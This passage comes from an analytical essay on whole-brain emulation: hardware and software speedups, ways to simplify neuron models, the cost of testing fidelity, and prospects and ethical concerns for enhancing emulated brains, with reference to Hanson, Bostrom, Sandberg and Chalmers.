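Part of this speedup made up for a poor initial match between the machine and the model. SpiNNaker's designers had built it to run in real time in 1-millisecond steps, but the microcircuit needed 0.1-millisecond steps. An emulation project could expect similar gains if it moved its model to an unfamiliar machine. On familiar machines, it would start with code that others had spent a decade optimising, so fewer easy speedups would remain.

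FPGA teams sped up their simulations with better circuits and better routes for the spikes. Between 2022 and 2023, the real-time factor fell fivefold with a tenth as many devices, although the machines from both years used 28-nanometre chips. Engineers can therefore gain a lot without waiting for a new generation of transistors, but they have to design the circuits for the task.

Claims of much larger gains often rest on weak comparisons. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a small network that ran each step 100 to 1,000 times faster on the SpiNNaker2 chip than on a consumer computer, but the code was not fully optimised for either machine. The chip also used 10 to 100 times more energy than the consumer machines to load data and communicate with its host.

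Energy is unlikely to limit the first human emulation. At 13 nanojoules per event, 170 trillion synapses receiving spikes at the microcircuit's average rate would draw about 7 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $700 an hour, compared with up to $80,000 to rent the chips. Communication over longer distances would add to the energy cost. A real synaptic event uses between 19 and 760 millionths of a nanojoule, so even the best machine uses at least 17,000 times as much energy per event as the brain. Hardware still has plenty of room to improve, but programmers can close little of that gap.

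### Limits on one emulation's speed

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a program. If a fraction *p* of the run time can go *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a simulation takes 100 hours, and programmers can speed up 90 of them by adding processors. If that part runs ten times faster, it takes 9 hours and the whole job takes 19, making it 5.3 times faster. Another tenfold improvement to the same part brings the total to 10.9 hours. This saves only 8.1 hours, compared with 81 for the first improvement, even if both take the same amount of work. With infinitely many processors, the job would still take 10 hours, so it can become at most ten times faster.

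In GeNN's simulation of the microcircuit, for example, each step starts four separate programs on the graphics processor. Each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds on one measured machine, or at least 10 microseconds per step. With a real-time factor of 0.27, the whole step takes 27 microseconds, so even infinitely fast arithmetic and memory would make the simulation at most 2.7 times faster. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, but in practice programmers work on that part next. Here, they might be able to combine the four programs into one.

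An emulation's time steps have to run in sequence because each one needs inputs from earlier steps. Within a step, processors can update billions of neurons at once. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* applies Amdahl's law to machine intelligence and finds grounds for optimism in how parallel the brain is. The simulation community aims to run 100 times faster than real time, which leaves 1 microsecond per step. Sending a single message between supercomputer nodes takes about half a microsecond on a modern link and 5 microseconds on an older one.

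Adding hardware can make a simulation slower. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, their simulation slowed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time, because the spikes had further to travel. Their method also depends on fitting all the synapses into memory on the chips. The next standard test networks have at least ten times as many neurons and are hard to fit. A human brain has as many synapses as 570,000 microcircuits, so at the same density it would need about 2.3 million Graphcore chips. An emulation would have to use larger, slower memory instead. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammalian brain.

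Communication between chips could be less demanding when simulating a whole brain than when simulating the microcircuit. Processors can wait as long as the shortest delay between their neurons before exchanging spikes. In the microcircuit that delay is a single time step, but signals between distant brain regions take much longer, often several milliseconds. If programmers put neighbouring tissue on neighbouring chips, distant chips could exchange spikes less often, though each chip would still have to finish its own calculations in time.

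Amdahl's law limits the speed of each emulation, but not the number of copies. In a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, the programmer François-René Rideau pairs it with Gustafson's law, the observation that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, so the sequential part matters less. An emulated brain doesn't get bigger when its owner buys more chips, but the owner can use them to run a second copy, which hardly needs to communicate with the first.

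### Hanson's forecast and the programmers' objections

Hanson expected the software that runs emulations to improve more slowly than other software. He said so in a discussion with programmers that began with *Em Software Engineering Bleg* (Hanson, 2014), a request for help with a chapter of his book on emulations. A possible reason is that, in the future described in that book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Programmers can speed up a search engine by inventing a new way to search, but an emulation has to keep computing what the brain computes.

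Hanson assumed that the cost of chips would fall faster than their speed would rise, which favours software that can run across many cheap processors. He also assumed that emulating a brain is much more parallel than most computing tasks. If both assumptions hold, emulations would benefit more from new hardware than most programs do, and less from new code.

The programmers who replied doubted that other software would be held back so much. One who knew compilers well said that most compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, aren't inherently sequential. Someone else noted that a debugger can be as parallel as the program it examines. If ordinary software can also run across many processors, emulations lose some of their hardware advantage over it. That objection weakens Hanson's contrast between parallel and serial software, but it doesn't explain how an emulation's own code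 could improve faster.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias also argued about whether programmers would have to keep rewriting their code for new machines. One pointed out that new hardware usually runs old programs, since programmers write in languages that don't depend on a particular chip. Others cited the video game *Duke Nukem Forever* as a counterexample, because its developers changed its engine at least twice and had to redo most of their work each time. The microcircuit teams could use the same general-purpose simulator on laptops and supercomputers, but they needed code written by hand for one type of chip to get the fastest results.

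Another objection is that copying an excellent programmer a thousand times would help less than it seems to, at least on large projects. Hanson expected brilliant emulated programmers to have little use for tools designed "for dummies", but several commenters replied that large programs are difficult for everyone and that good programmers rely on the same tools to manage the complexity. However, *The Age of Em* predicts that low wages for emulations would push programmers to care more about performance and less about convenience. Emulation code would be an obvious place to use that cheap labour.

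Hanson's claim seems right as long as the brain model stays fixed. Microcircuit code has to make about 96,000 deliveries per step, however well it is written, and simulating a human brain firing at the same rate would take about 54 billion. Better code can make each delivery faster, and future chips may make it much faster still. Reducing the number of deliveries requires changing the model.

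## Simplifying the model of each neuron

Modellers can reduce the computation an emulation needs by simplifying the model of each neuron. This is riskier than speeding up the code, because a simpler model produces slightly different outputs by design, and someone has to decide whether the differences matter.

Most of the methods simplify the model of the cell but leave its synapses unchanged. They save a lot of arithmetic but little memory, which limits what a human emulation could gain from them.

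### Merging compartments

The most cautious method simplifies a cell's shape while trying to preserve its electrical behaviour. A detailed compartment model can divide a cortical neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive its input) into hundreds of pieces. *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that replaces each main dendrite and its side branches with a single cylinder. The program calculates the cylinder's length and width so that a steady current entering at the far tip changes the voltage in the cell body by the same amount as before. It then moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder where it affects the cell body as it did from the original branch. Synapses that land in the same place share one set of equations, though each keeps its own timing.

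For a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, this reduced 642 compartments to 50. Both versions then received the same random input through 10,000 synapses. The detailed cell fired 11.8 times a second and the reduced one 11.3 times. Their spike times scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every spike in one version occurs at nearly the same moment as a spike in the other. Simulating 50 seconds took 2,906 seconds with the detailed cell and 69 with the reduced one, which is 42 times faster. Other cells and more synapses gave speed-ups of up to 250 times.

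The reduced cell still responded differently when the team activated 12 synapses along one branch in different orders, although its peak voltages were several millivolts too high. It could also still produce a calcium spike in its largest dendrite followed by a burst of firing, though the burst sometimes had one spike too many.

The match was much worse at low firing rates when the cell's synapses included NMDA receptors, which let in more current if the membrane around them is already excited. It improved above about 7 spikes per second, but human cortical neurons often average only 0.5 to 4, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In a test of 88 more cells of eight types, the average score also varied by type, from 0.43 to 0.86.

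Branches that share a cylinder also share a voltage, which is roughly the average of their original voltages. The reduced cell therefore loses any electrical spike that was confined to one small branch. A learning rule that depends on the voltage around each synapse would have to use this average too, and could strengthen the wrong synapses.

Modellers have been able to shrink their models of neurons for some time. In *Model reduction of strong-weak neurons*, Du, Sorensen and Cox (2014) cite earlier reductions of at least tenfold for strongly excitable cells and a hundredfold or more for weakly excitable ones. But in *A flexible, fast and systematic method to obtain reduced compartmental models*, Wybo and Senn (2019) explain that the more advanced mathematical methods didn't work with standard simulators, while each simpler method suited only the problem it was designed for. Amsalem and colleagues'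 program works with a standard simulator and needs no manual tuning. With such a program, an emulation project could simplify a billion cells with hardly more design effort than it would need for one.

### From five compartments to a point

Replacing a cell with a point neuron removes its shape. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 4 million operations per second with five compartments and 0.3 million with a point. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so the change would cut the total from 280 trillion operations per second to 21 trillion. An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion in ordinary arithmetic, so simulating the neurons would take about four chips before the change and a third of a chip after it, not counting the synapses.

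That is a thirteenfold reduction, but a project can make it only once, because a point neuron has no compartments left to merge. Modellers could still switch to a cruder point neuron. The simplest leaky integrate-and-fire model takes as few as 4 operations per millisecond, or 4,000 per second. But it tracks only the voltage, so it has no other variables to remove.

The fly models suggest that point neurons are good enough for some short pathways from sensation to movement. Cortical pyramidal cells seem harder to model as points, and the best evidence for this comes from attempts to imitate them with artificial neural networks.

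### Training a network to imitate a cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random input to a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict this output from the input alone. They needed a seven-layer network to match the simulated cell well at one-millisecond resolution. It predicted the voltage with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation.

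The score for spike predictions is the chance that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond when the cell fired than in a random millisecond when it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the network scored 0.991. Because most milliseconds are silent, even a score this high allows many errors. If the cell fires once in a second, the network will, on average, rate about nine silent milliseconds as more likely to contain a spike than the one that did. Many of them are probably right beside the real spike, in which case the network's timing is only slightly off.

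When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with only one hidden layer matched it just as well. One kind of receptor therefore accounts for most of the cell's complexity, which the team couldn't have learned from a wiring diagram alone.

The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), adds that the imitation still worked well on inputs very different from its training inputs. This matters because a working brain doesn't send its cells random input. But the network learned from a simulation, so it would also have copied any mistakes in it.

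Beniaguev and colleagues warned that a much smaller network might do the same job, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents one that does. The model has about 20 memory values that fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. A small network updates these values from the cell's inputs and previous state. In the most efficient version, the model first adds up the inputs on each of 45 branches, so the small network receives 45 sums instead of more than a thousand separate inputs.

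| Model of the rat cell | Trained parameters | Spike score | Voltage error (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | About 10 million | 0.991 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 0.991 | 0.64 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 0.992 | 0.64 |
| The same, with inputs added up by branch | 8,100 | 0.992 | 0.64 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.29 |

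In three years, the number of parameters needed to model this cell fell more than a thousandfold, so most of the original 10 million reflected a poor choice of network rather than the cell's complexity. This gives some support to Hanson's expectation that a few key insights would bring large savings. The smallest version worked less well when the team scrambled the order of the synapses, so it depends on information about which synapses are neighbours, which a connectome would supply.

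The point neuron did badly, but better training might improve its results, because Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted point neurons never reached the threshold for firing. If they are right, a neuron that never fires can get a spike score of 0.91, so a high score may not mean that a model reproduces spikes well.

Imitating human cells may require larger networks. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares a human pyramidal cell from the upper cortex with a similar rat cell. At every depth tested, networks imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

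A model with few parameters can still take a lot of arithmetic. Spieler and colleagues' smallest accurate network uses about 37 million operations per simulated second, nine times as many as a five-compartment neuron. One can estimate the operations needed for the more detailed cells by multiplying their number of compartments by 1.2 million per second, which *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) gives for a single neuron with realistic ion channels. The result is probably too low, since the rat cell has a dozen kinds of channel.

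| Model of one neuron | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|
| 642 compartments | 770 million |
| 50 compartments | 60 million |
| Small imitating network | 37 million |
| Five compartments | 4 million |
| Point neuron | 0.3 million |

Going from hundreds of compartments per cell to point neurons gives a saving of about 2,600-fold, which fits Hanson's "several orders of magnitude". A project would get all of it only if its first emulation were that detailed and point neurons turned out to be good enough. If it started with five compartments per cell, it would get only the thirteenfold saving.

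Memory limits the gain further. The synapses of a human emulation fill the memory of about 40,000 H100s, and those chips can perform about 31 million operations per second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Once a neuron model needs fewer operations than that, simplifying it further doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to run a copy at normal speed. The owner can still use the spare computing power to run the copy faster. At five times human speed, for example, the neurons' calculations take more than half of the 20 microseconds available for each step, and point neurons would cut that time to about one microsecond.

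The networks that imitate neurons would also need some extra memory. More than half of the smallest network's parameters are weights on its inputs, which an emulation has to store anyway. If every human neuron had its own network, the remaining parameters, roughly 3,600 per cell, would take up about 1.2 petabytes, a third of what the synapses take up. Cells of the same type could perhaps share a network.

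### Replacing a whole circuit

The most radical option is to replace a whole circuit, including its synapses, with a program that has the same effect on the rest of the brain. Neurons are slow and noisy, so the brain may use dozens of them for an operation that a chip could do in a few instructions. If so, copying every neuron takes far more computation than the operation requires.

Replacing the cerebellum would remove about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but free hardly any memory, because those neurons are mostly tiny and have few connections. A Japanese team's simulation of a human-sized cerebellum, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, had only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3% of the 170 trillion in the estimate for a whole emulation. Large memory savings would have to come from the cortex, which nobody knows how to divide into circuits with separate jobs.

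The replacement would be easier to train after the first emulation than before it, because more data would be available. Even for the worm, Zanichelli and colleagues report that a highly predictive model based purely on data might need almost ten times as many neural recordings as currently exist. The owner of a working emulation could record every neuron for as long as necessary and stimulate any of them at will.

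However, a circuit's response depends on its past as well as its current input, so a replacement that matched the circuit at first would soon stop matching it unless it changed with experience in the same way. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, that part of the model would also no longer be an emulation, because it would produce the right outputs by different internal steps. The more circuits a project replaced this way, the more the result would resemble an ordinary AI system trained to act like a particular person.

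### Checking that the emulation is still the same

Hanson imagined a sanity check after each shortcut, which would catch the worst failures. If a simpler neuron caused seizures or nonsense, the developers would know within minutes and could go back to the previous version. They could also start both versions from the same saved state and have the same conversation with each, which is impossible with a living brain.

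Because brain activity is chaotic, the two conversations wouldn't match word for word even if the shortcut were harmless. The developers would have to compare averages over many runs, and small differences take a lot of runs to detect. A common rule of thumb is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the number of runs of each version, *σ* is how much scores usually vary between runs (the standard deviation) and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Suppose scores on a memory test vary by 10 points. To detect a shortcut that costs 5 points, the developers need 64 runs of each version. To detect one that costs 1 point, they need 1,600.

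Each further simplification of the neuron model takes more work to verify. Developers would presumably start with the simplifications that save the most computation. Later ones save less, so they are worth making only if they also do less harm, and ruling out smaller harms takes more test runs. Simplifications that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, and the twentieth could interact with any of the 19 before it.

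Extra copies allow more runs at once, but they don't make any single run shorter, and some kinds of damage take a long time to appear. Suppose a simplified learning rule makes a synapse 0.1% too strong each day. Nobody would notice after a day, but after a year the synapse would be 44% too strong. If the errors were random, making the synapse too strong on some days and too weak on others, they would mostly cancel out and leave it wrong by about 2%. The standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, errors smaller than the brain's own noise, seems reasonable for random errors, but a consistent error can be far smaller than the noise and still add up. (Modellers often add stabilising terms to learning rules to prevent runaway growth, and these would limit some of the drift.)

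A test of long-term memory or character therefore needs a lot of simulated time. At five times human speed, a one-year test takes about ten weeks. If the chips for each copy cost $40,000 an hour, testing one copy costs about $70 million. Testing 64 copies of each version costs about $9 billion, or somewhat less if the simplified copies are cheaper to run.

Developers could save time by testing many shortcuts in one batch. If a batch of 16 failed because of a single bad shortcut, they could find that shortcut by testing half of the batch, then half of what remained, and so on. This would take four more rounds, or about 40 weeks. Testing all 16 in parallel, each on its own, would take ten weeks but need far more chips.

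Simplification partly solves this problem, because simpler neuron models can run faster. At 50 times human speed, a one-year test would take about a week. Early simplifications could therefore make later ones quicker to test, at least until communication between chips limited the speed.

Even a week is a long time in Hanson's scenario, where rival projects are racing each other. A project with a narrow lead would be tempted to rely on the sanity check. The check could miss a gradual loss of new memories, damage to a rarely used skill, poor judgement under stress, or a slow change in what the emulation cares about. Asking the emulation might not help, since it would be judging itself with the altered brain.

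How much this matters depends on how the emulation will be used. Hanson, quoted in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, expected a project to start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of people in some profession. An employer could restart an emulated worker from the same saved state every morning, so its errors would have at most a day to build up. A sanity check and a test of job performance might then be enough. Someone who hoped to survive as an emulation would need the long test, as would a project whose emulated researchers had to learn from years of work.

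A simplification that passes its tests may also need retesting later. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, which describes software for deriving simplified neurons, notes that the right mathematical form may depend on the state of the living brain and on the network around the cell. A simplification that works while the emulation is calm and awake might fail when the emulation is asleep or frightened.

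### The least detail that would be enough

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that some level of detail is sufficient, each neuron's model can be simplified only so far before the emulation stops behaving like the original. They call the choice of which properties are relevant "a crucial issue" and note that the answer depends on what counts as success. The minimum level of detail could therefore vary with the emulation's purpose. An emulation that only has to do a day's accounting might need less detail than one that has to remain recognisably the same person for decades.

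Experiments on single cells can't determine how simple a neuron model can be, because they don't show how accurate each cell has to be. Brains are noisy, and a person might behave normally even if a fifth of each neuron's spikes came at the wrong time. But some synapses grow stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after, so a simplified neuron that fires a few milliseconds late could reverse what a synapse learns. Finding out how much these timing errors matter requires simulating networks that learn over long periods. Amsalem and colleagues propose simplifying every neuron in a large network as a next step, partly because simpler cells would take less computation and make such long simulations practical.

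Zanichelli and colleagues also consider the necessary level of detail an empirical question. Studies already disagree about which neuron model is the most efficient, since the answer depends on the test and the accuracy required. The group proposes collecting detailed recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a model needs. This would be a good start, but the minimum detail needed for a fly might not be enough for a human cortex, whose cells seem to be harder to imitate.

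The most direct experiment would be to remove details from a working emulation until it failed. Nobody can do this yet for a human or any other mammal. The first human emulation that works will show that its level of detail is enough, but not how much of that detail is unnecessary.

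## Altering the emulated brain to make it more capable

Better code and simpler neuron models make an emulation cheaper or faster to run but leave it with the same mind. An emulated accountant running at five times human speed would still make the original's mistakes. Someone has to change the brain model deliberately to get a better accountant from the same template.

Bostrom expected changes to an emulated brain to be easy to try. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he suggests adding neurons to one area of an emulation's cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable, and seeing what happens. The same experiment on a living brain would be far harder. Bostrom doesn't estimate how often such changes would help, and they could be easy to make but rarely useful.

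### Limits that an emulation escapes

Evolution has had a long time to improve the human brain, so anyone who proposes an easy improvement should explain why people don't have it already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) base a test for enhancements to living people on this question. A proposal can pass if conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, if people now want something that natural selection didn't favour, or if engineers have a tool that evolution lacked.

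Biological constraints limited the size of the human brain. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. More brain growth after birth would avoid that problem, but a longer childhood was dangerous for hunter-gatherers. An emulation doesn't eat and is never born, so none of these constraints would stop it from having a bigger brain.

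Bostrom adds cooling and signal delay to the list. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a brain can be at most 60 centimetres wide if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A human brain is well within that limit, but most of its axons are much slower. Axons also take up space, so adding more pushes other parts of the brain further apart. In an emulation, a connection is an entry in memory, and a programmer can choose its delay.

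Memory is still a limit, but a much looser one. Suppose a project adds 20 million neurons to an area of 200 million neurons, about 1% of the cortex. If each new neuron has 5,000 incoming and 5,000 outgoing synapses, that makes 200 billion new synapses. At 20 bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 50 H100 chips and add $100 to an hourly bill of $80,000. Doubling the number of neurons in the whole cortex, with the same number of synapses per neuron, would add about 25,000 chips and $50,000 an hour.

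Bostrom's other example, changing how excitable the neurons are, does worse on the test. Evolution could have made neurons more excitable with small changes to their ion channels, without a larger skull. Extra firing does use energy, which an emulation could ignore. But brains also have to remain stable. Suppose each spike in a region causes, on average, *m* further spikes there. One spike arriving from outside then leads to a total of

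$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

spikes, as long as *m* is below 1. If *m* is 0.9, the total is 10. Making the neurons 5% more responsive raises *m* to 0.945 and the total to 18. Making them 12% more responsive pushes *m* above 1, and the activity grows without limit, much as it does in a seizure. Real brains have inhibition and other feedback that dampen this growth, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, if excitability is near a good setting already, experimenters will mostly find ways to make it worse.

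Bostrom and Sandberg are similarly cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, since sleep does more than save energy. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an update of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe still warn that attempts to enhance poorly understood complex systems often fail or backfire. The test can show that a change isn't obviously hopeless, but researchers would still have to make it work.

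### Wiring in new neurons

A scan records where the existing neurons connect, but not where added neurons should connect. A programmer could connect the new neurons at random, following the typical connection rates for their cell types. This would probably disturb the brain area at first, because thousands of meaningless signals would reach neurons that had learned to respond to the existing signals.

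A gentler method is to duplicate neurons that already work. Suppose a neuron with activity *a* acts on its target through a synapse of strength *w*. The programmer makes a second neuron with the same inputs and halves the strength of both outputs. The target then receives

$$\frac{w}{2}a + \frac{w}{2}a = wa$$

which is what it received before. AI researchers have used the same trick to widen artificial neural networks without losing what they had learned.

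The enlarged area would do nothing new at first, because each copied neuron would always fire together with its original. The copies become useful only if learning makes them differ from the originals, and with identical inputs and no noise they would stay identical. The programmer therefore has to give them slightly different inputs or add some randomness, then let the emulation practise. This learning depends on an accurate rule for how synapses change with experience, which is one of the main things missing from present brain models.

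Some evidence suggests that cortex can adapt to process whatever signals reach it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an experiment in which researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features. People blind since early life can also use their visual cortex to read Braille. But the hippocampus is needed to form new memories of facts and events, and no other region takes over if it is lost.

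These examples mostly involve young brains. An early template would probably come from an adult, whose cortex is less adaptable and whose brain regions have spent decades adjusting to one another. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, until after a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. Programmers might be able to restore a childlike capacity for learning in one area, but this could also overwrite the knowledge already stored there.

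Nobody knows how long the learning would take. A child needs many years to turn a cortex into an educated mind. If the new neurons needed five years of experience, an emulation running at five times human speed would take a year to provide it. At $40,000 an hour for chips, that year would cost about $350 million. The project could copy the trained result, so it would pay this only once per successful design, but it would also have to pay for each design that failed.

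The new neurons might cause seizures, interfere with old memories or learn nothing useful. An improved area might not improve the whole mind if the regions that receive its output couldn't use the extra information. An enlarged area could also gain too much influence over the others, and so change the emulation's personality or values.

Failures would also be hard to interpret. As the example of the two neurons and the hidden signal showed, a model with the wrong connection strengths can behave normally until somebody changes it. If adding neurons made an emulation worse, the cause might be the neurons themselves, or adding them might have exposed an error already in the template.

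### Evidence from bigger brains

People with larger brains score slightly higher on tests of mental ability. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33, from a 2005 study by Michael McDaniel. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig's team pooled 88 studies and found a weaker correlation, about 0.24. Brain size therefore accounts for roughly 6 to 11% of the variation in scores.

The correlation between brain volume and IQ roughly predicts that someone with a brain 10% larger than average would score about 4 to 5 points higher, since one standard deviation is about 10% for brain volume and 15 points for IQ. That difference is modest, and the extra tissue may not cause all of it, because genes or childhood conditions that enlarge brains may also improve them in other ways. The same calculation gives about 36 to 50 extra points for doubling the brain, but that extrapolation is unreliable because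 nobody in the data has a brain twice the normal size.

Animal experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal's team reported breeding guppies for large or small brains. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed by about 9% relative to body size. The large-brained females were better at telling two symbols from four. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced roughly a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

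Those drawbacks support the argument about evolutionary limits, since an emulation has no gut and bears no young. But breeding acts on genes, which affect all of development, so the large-brained fish grew up with their extra neurons and the rest of the brain developed around them. A small advantage in counting is also weak evidence of how much a human engineer or scientist would gain.

The mouse evidence is closer to Bostrom's proposal because it involves the cortex. The gene ARHGAP11B, which humans have but other living apes don't, increases the number of fetal cells that produce cortical neurons. In 2021 Wieland Huttner's group reported that adult mice carrying the gene had a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers, and that they showed more flexible memory and less anxiety.

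So a brain that didn't evolve with extra cortical neurons can apparently put them to some use. However, the mice had these neurons from before birth, and the gene may have affected their behaviour in other ways. A better result on a memory task also can't be converted into a gain in general intelligence. (The lower anxiety is a useful warning, since an experimenter who wanted only a better memory would have changed the animals' temperament as well.)

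Comparisons between species also give reason to doubt that size alone makes a brain more capable. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees, but only a fifth as large as those of sperm whales. Bostrom (1998) accepts that a large cortex isn't enough for human intelligence, and suggests that relatively simple changes to a few basic parameters of brain development might explain the difference in intelligence between humans and other animals. If so, finding the right parameters could matter much more than adding neurons. But these parameters control how a brain grows, so changing them may not improve an emulation of an adult brain, which has already grown.

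This evidence makes it plausible that extra neurons would help, especially if they are present from early in development. But none of it comes from adding neurons to an adult cortex and waiting for them to learn, which the owner of an adult template would have to do first.

### Not knowing what to change

A programmer can run an old program in an emulator without understanding it, as Hanson points out in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Adding a feature to the program would be hard without that understanding.

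The philosopher David Chalmers makes a more general version of this point in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a way of making intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction doesn't, because getting better at it wouldn't make children more intelligent. Chalmers argues that emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of the same brain.

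With most technologies, doing the same thing better gives a better product, but a perfect emulation of an average mathematician is still an average mathematician. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so running the emulation faster wouldn't change this. The argument applies only to emulation by itself, and Chalmers allows that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from them to build something better by another method.

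Hanson's pessimism about modifying emulated brains comes partly from experience with software. In the mailing-list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to decades-old financial programs for which nobody has the source code. A programmer given only the machine instructions of dozens of such programs would find it very hard to extract a clean, general version. Attempts to reorganise old software have had limited success even when the source code was available.

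Rafal Smigrodzki disagreed with Hanson and thought the comparison misleading. He argued that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, so there should be much less to understand than the finished wiring suggests. Emulations would also let researchers read the state of every cell. Smigrodzki pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing large parts of the brain's motor system. He reasoned that if such crude equipment can replace a whole stage of processing, full access to an emulated brain ought to allow much more.

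Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows how many other details the brain's basic principles depend on. That seems fair. Movement is also a favourable case, because engineers can see where the limb should go. They have no such target for the part of the brain that judges whether a proof is promising.

Being able to observe everything in an emulated brain would help researchers, but they might still not understand how it works. Researchers can already read every number inside an artificial neural network, yet they struggle to explain much of what large ones do. Still, an emulation would give neuroscientists far more access than they have ever had. They could silence one cell, replay the same second of thought and compare the results, then do this for a million other cells. These experiments would probably teach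 them something about what to change.

*The Age of Em* allows for a limited set of tweaks to emulated brains, eventually including 1,000 useful ones. Their total effect depends on how large they are and how they combine. If each one improved performance by 0.1% and all of them worked together, they would multiply performance by 2.7. At 1% each, they would multiply it by about 21,000, which is too large a gain to call limited. Presumably most tweaks suit only some people or some jobs, overlap with one another, or are very small.

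### Testing changes on copies

Researchers who don't know which changes would improve an emulated brain can still use trial and error. They can copy the emulation, alter the copy, test it and return to the saved state if the change was bad. Evolution produced brains without anyone understanding how they work, and researchers' guesses could be better informed than random mutations.

Finding improvements by guesswork is difficult because so many guesses have to be tested. Suppose a project wants to find which of 1,000 possible alterations raise scores on an hour-long test by 5 points, when scores vary by 10 points between runs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for fidelity tests, it needs 64 runs of each version, or about 64,000 hours of thought. At $8,000 an hour, that would cost about $510 million. Finding improvements of only 1 point would cost about $13 billion. Even if every alteration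 were useless, about 25 would appear to help by luck, so the project would have to retest the apparent winners.

If simpler neurons and better code cut the cost of emulation a hundredfold, the first search would cost about $5 million. Easy gains in efficiency could therefore make a second round of gains in quality affordable. But the larger improvements would tend to come first because they are easier to find. Later searches would have to detect smaller effects, and each halving of the effect size quadruples the number of runs needed.

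An hour-long test would also suit some changes much better than others. Experimenters can see the effect of changing a cell's excitability within minutes, whereas added neurons might need years of practice before they did anything. Wisdom, scientific creativity and good judgement may take years to assess even in ordinary people. A project that selected changes using short tests could therefore produce an emulation that excels at those tests without necessarily improving in these other abilities.

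Brains tolerate a lot of damage. Some children who have half of their cerebrum removed to treat epilepsy go on to walk, talk and attend school. This suggests that many alterations would leave an emulation working, so the search for improvements wouldn't have to stop after every mistake. But this tolerance doesn't make improvements more common, and it may make harmful changes harder to notice, because the rest of the brain would compensate for them.

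If emulations are conscious, each of the 64,000 runs in the first search would be an hour in the life of a person, often an impaired one. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the important inner aspects of its mind, including consciousness. An alteration could cause terror, confusion or pain, perhaps in a form the copy couldn't report. Restoring the saved state recovers the healthy template but doesn't undo what the altered copy went through.

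The person who was scanned might agree to these experiments beforehand, but it isn't clear that they can consent for the thousands of copies who will undergo them instead. Asking each copy first would be better, although a copy its employer made minutes earlier has little power to refuse. The people most willing to experiment on themselves in this way may also be the least cautious about changes to their values.

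Experimenters could reduce the harm by practising on emulated animals, stopping a run at the first sign of distress and testing isolated circuits before whole minds. These precautions slow the work. Laws requiring them would raise recalcitrance further, though such laws might be justified.

### Where emulation becomes AI design

A brain with extra neurons has states the original never had. So a brain with even one added neuron no longer meets Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation, even if nobody could notice the difference in conversation.

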